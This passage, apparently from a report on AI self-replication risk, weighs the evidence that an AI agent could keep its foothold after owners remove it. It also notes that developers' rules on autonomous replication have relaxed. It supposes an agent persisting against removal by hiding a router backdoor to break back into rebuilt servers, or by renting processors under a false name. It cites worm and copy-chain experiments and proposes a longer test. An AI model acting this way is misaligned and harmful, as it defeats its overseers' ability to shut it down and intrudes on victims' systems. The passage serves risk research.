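Developers' formal rules on autonomous replication have become less strict. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic's 2026 policy no longer lists it among the capabilities that trigger stronger safeguards, and that OpenAI has moved it to a research category that doesn't hold up releases.

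### After the owner finds out

Keeping access after repairs is the condition with the least evidence. It was among the models' weakest areas in AISI's component tests. Air and colleagues ended their chain of copies while the last one was still working, and no defender had tried to remove any of them. Their agents and the test worm showed that an AI can reach suitable processors and make further copies, at least in environments researchers had prepared, but neither had to regain access after being removed.

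Human intruders have kept lasting footholds, but often on routers and similar devices, which can't run a large model. An AI agent could leave a small backdoor on a router, wait for the owner to rebuild the expensive server connected to it, and then break into the server again. This would work only if a copy of the agent was running elsewhere in the meantime and the owner hadn't closed the route from the router to the server.

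Renting processors under a false name may be the better way for an AI agent to survive, since it would keep the processors even if a victim removed it from their network. But the agent would then depend on a steady income and on a cloud provider that can close its account.

Researchers could settle some of this by letting an AI-driven worm spread through a test network with only a few suitable processors while a security team removes copies and cancels credentials for several weeks. If the number of copies climbed back after each clean-up, this condition would have real support. The worm's seven-day experiments showed growth but were too short to test lasting control.
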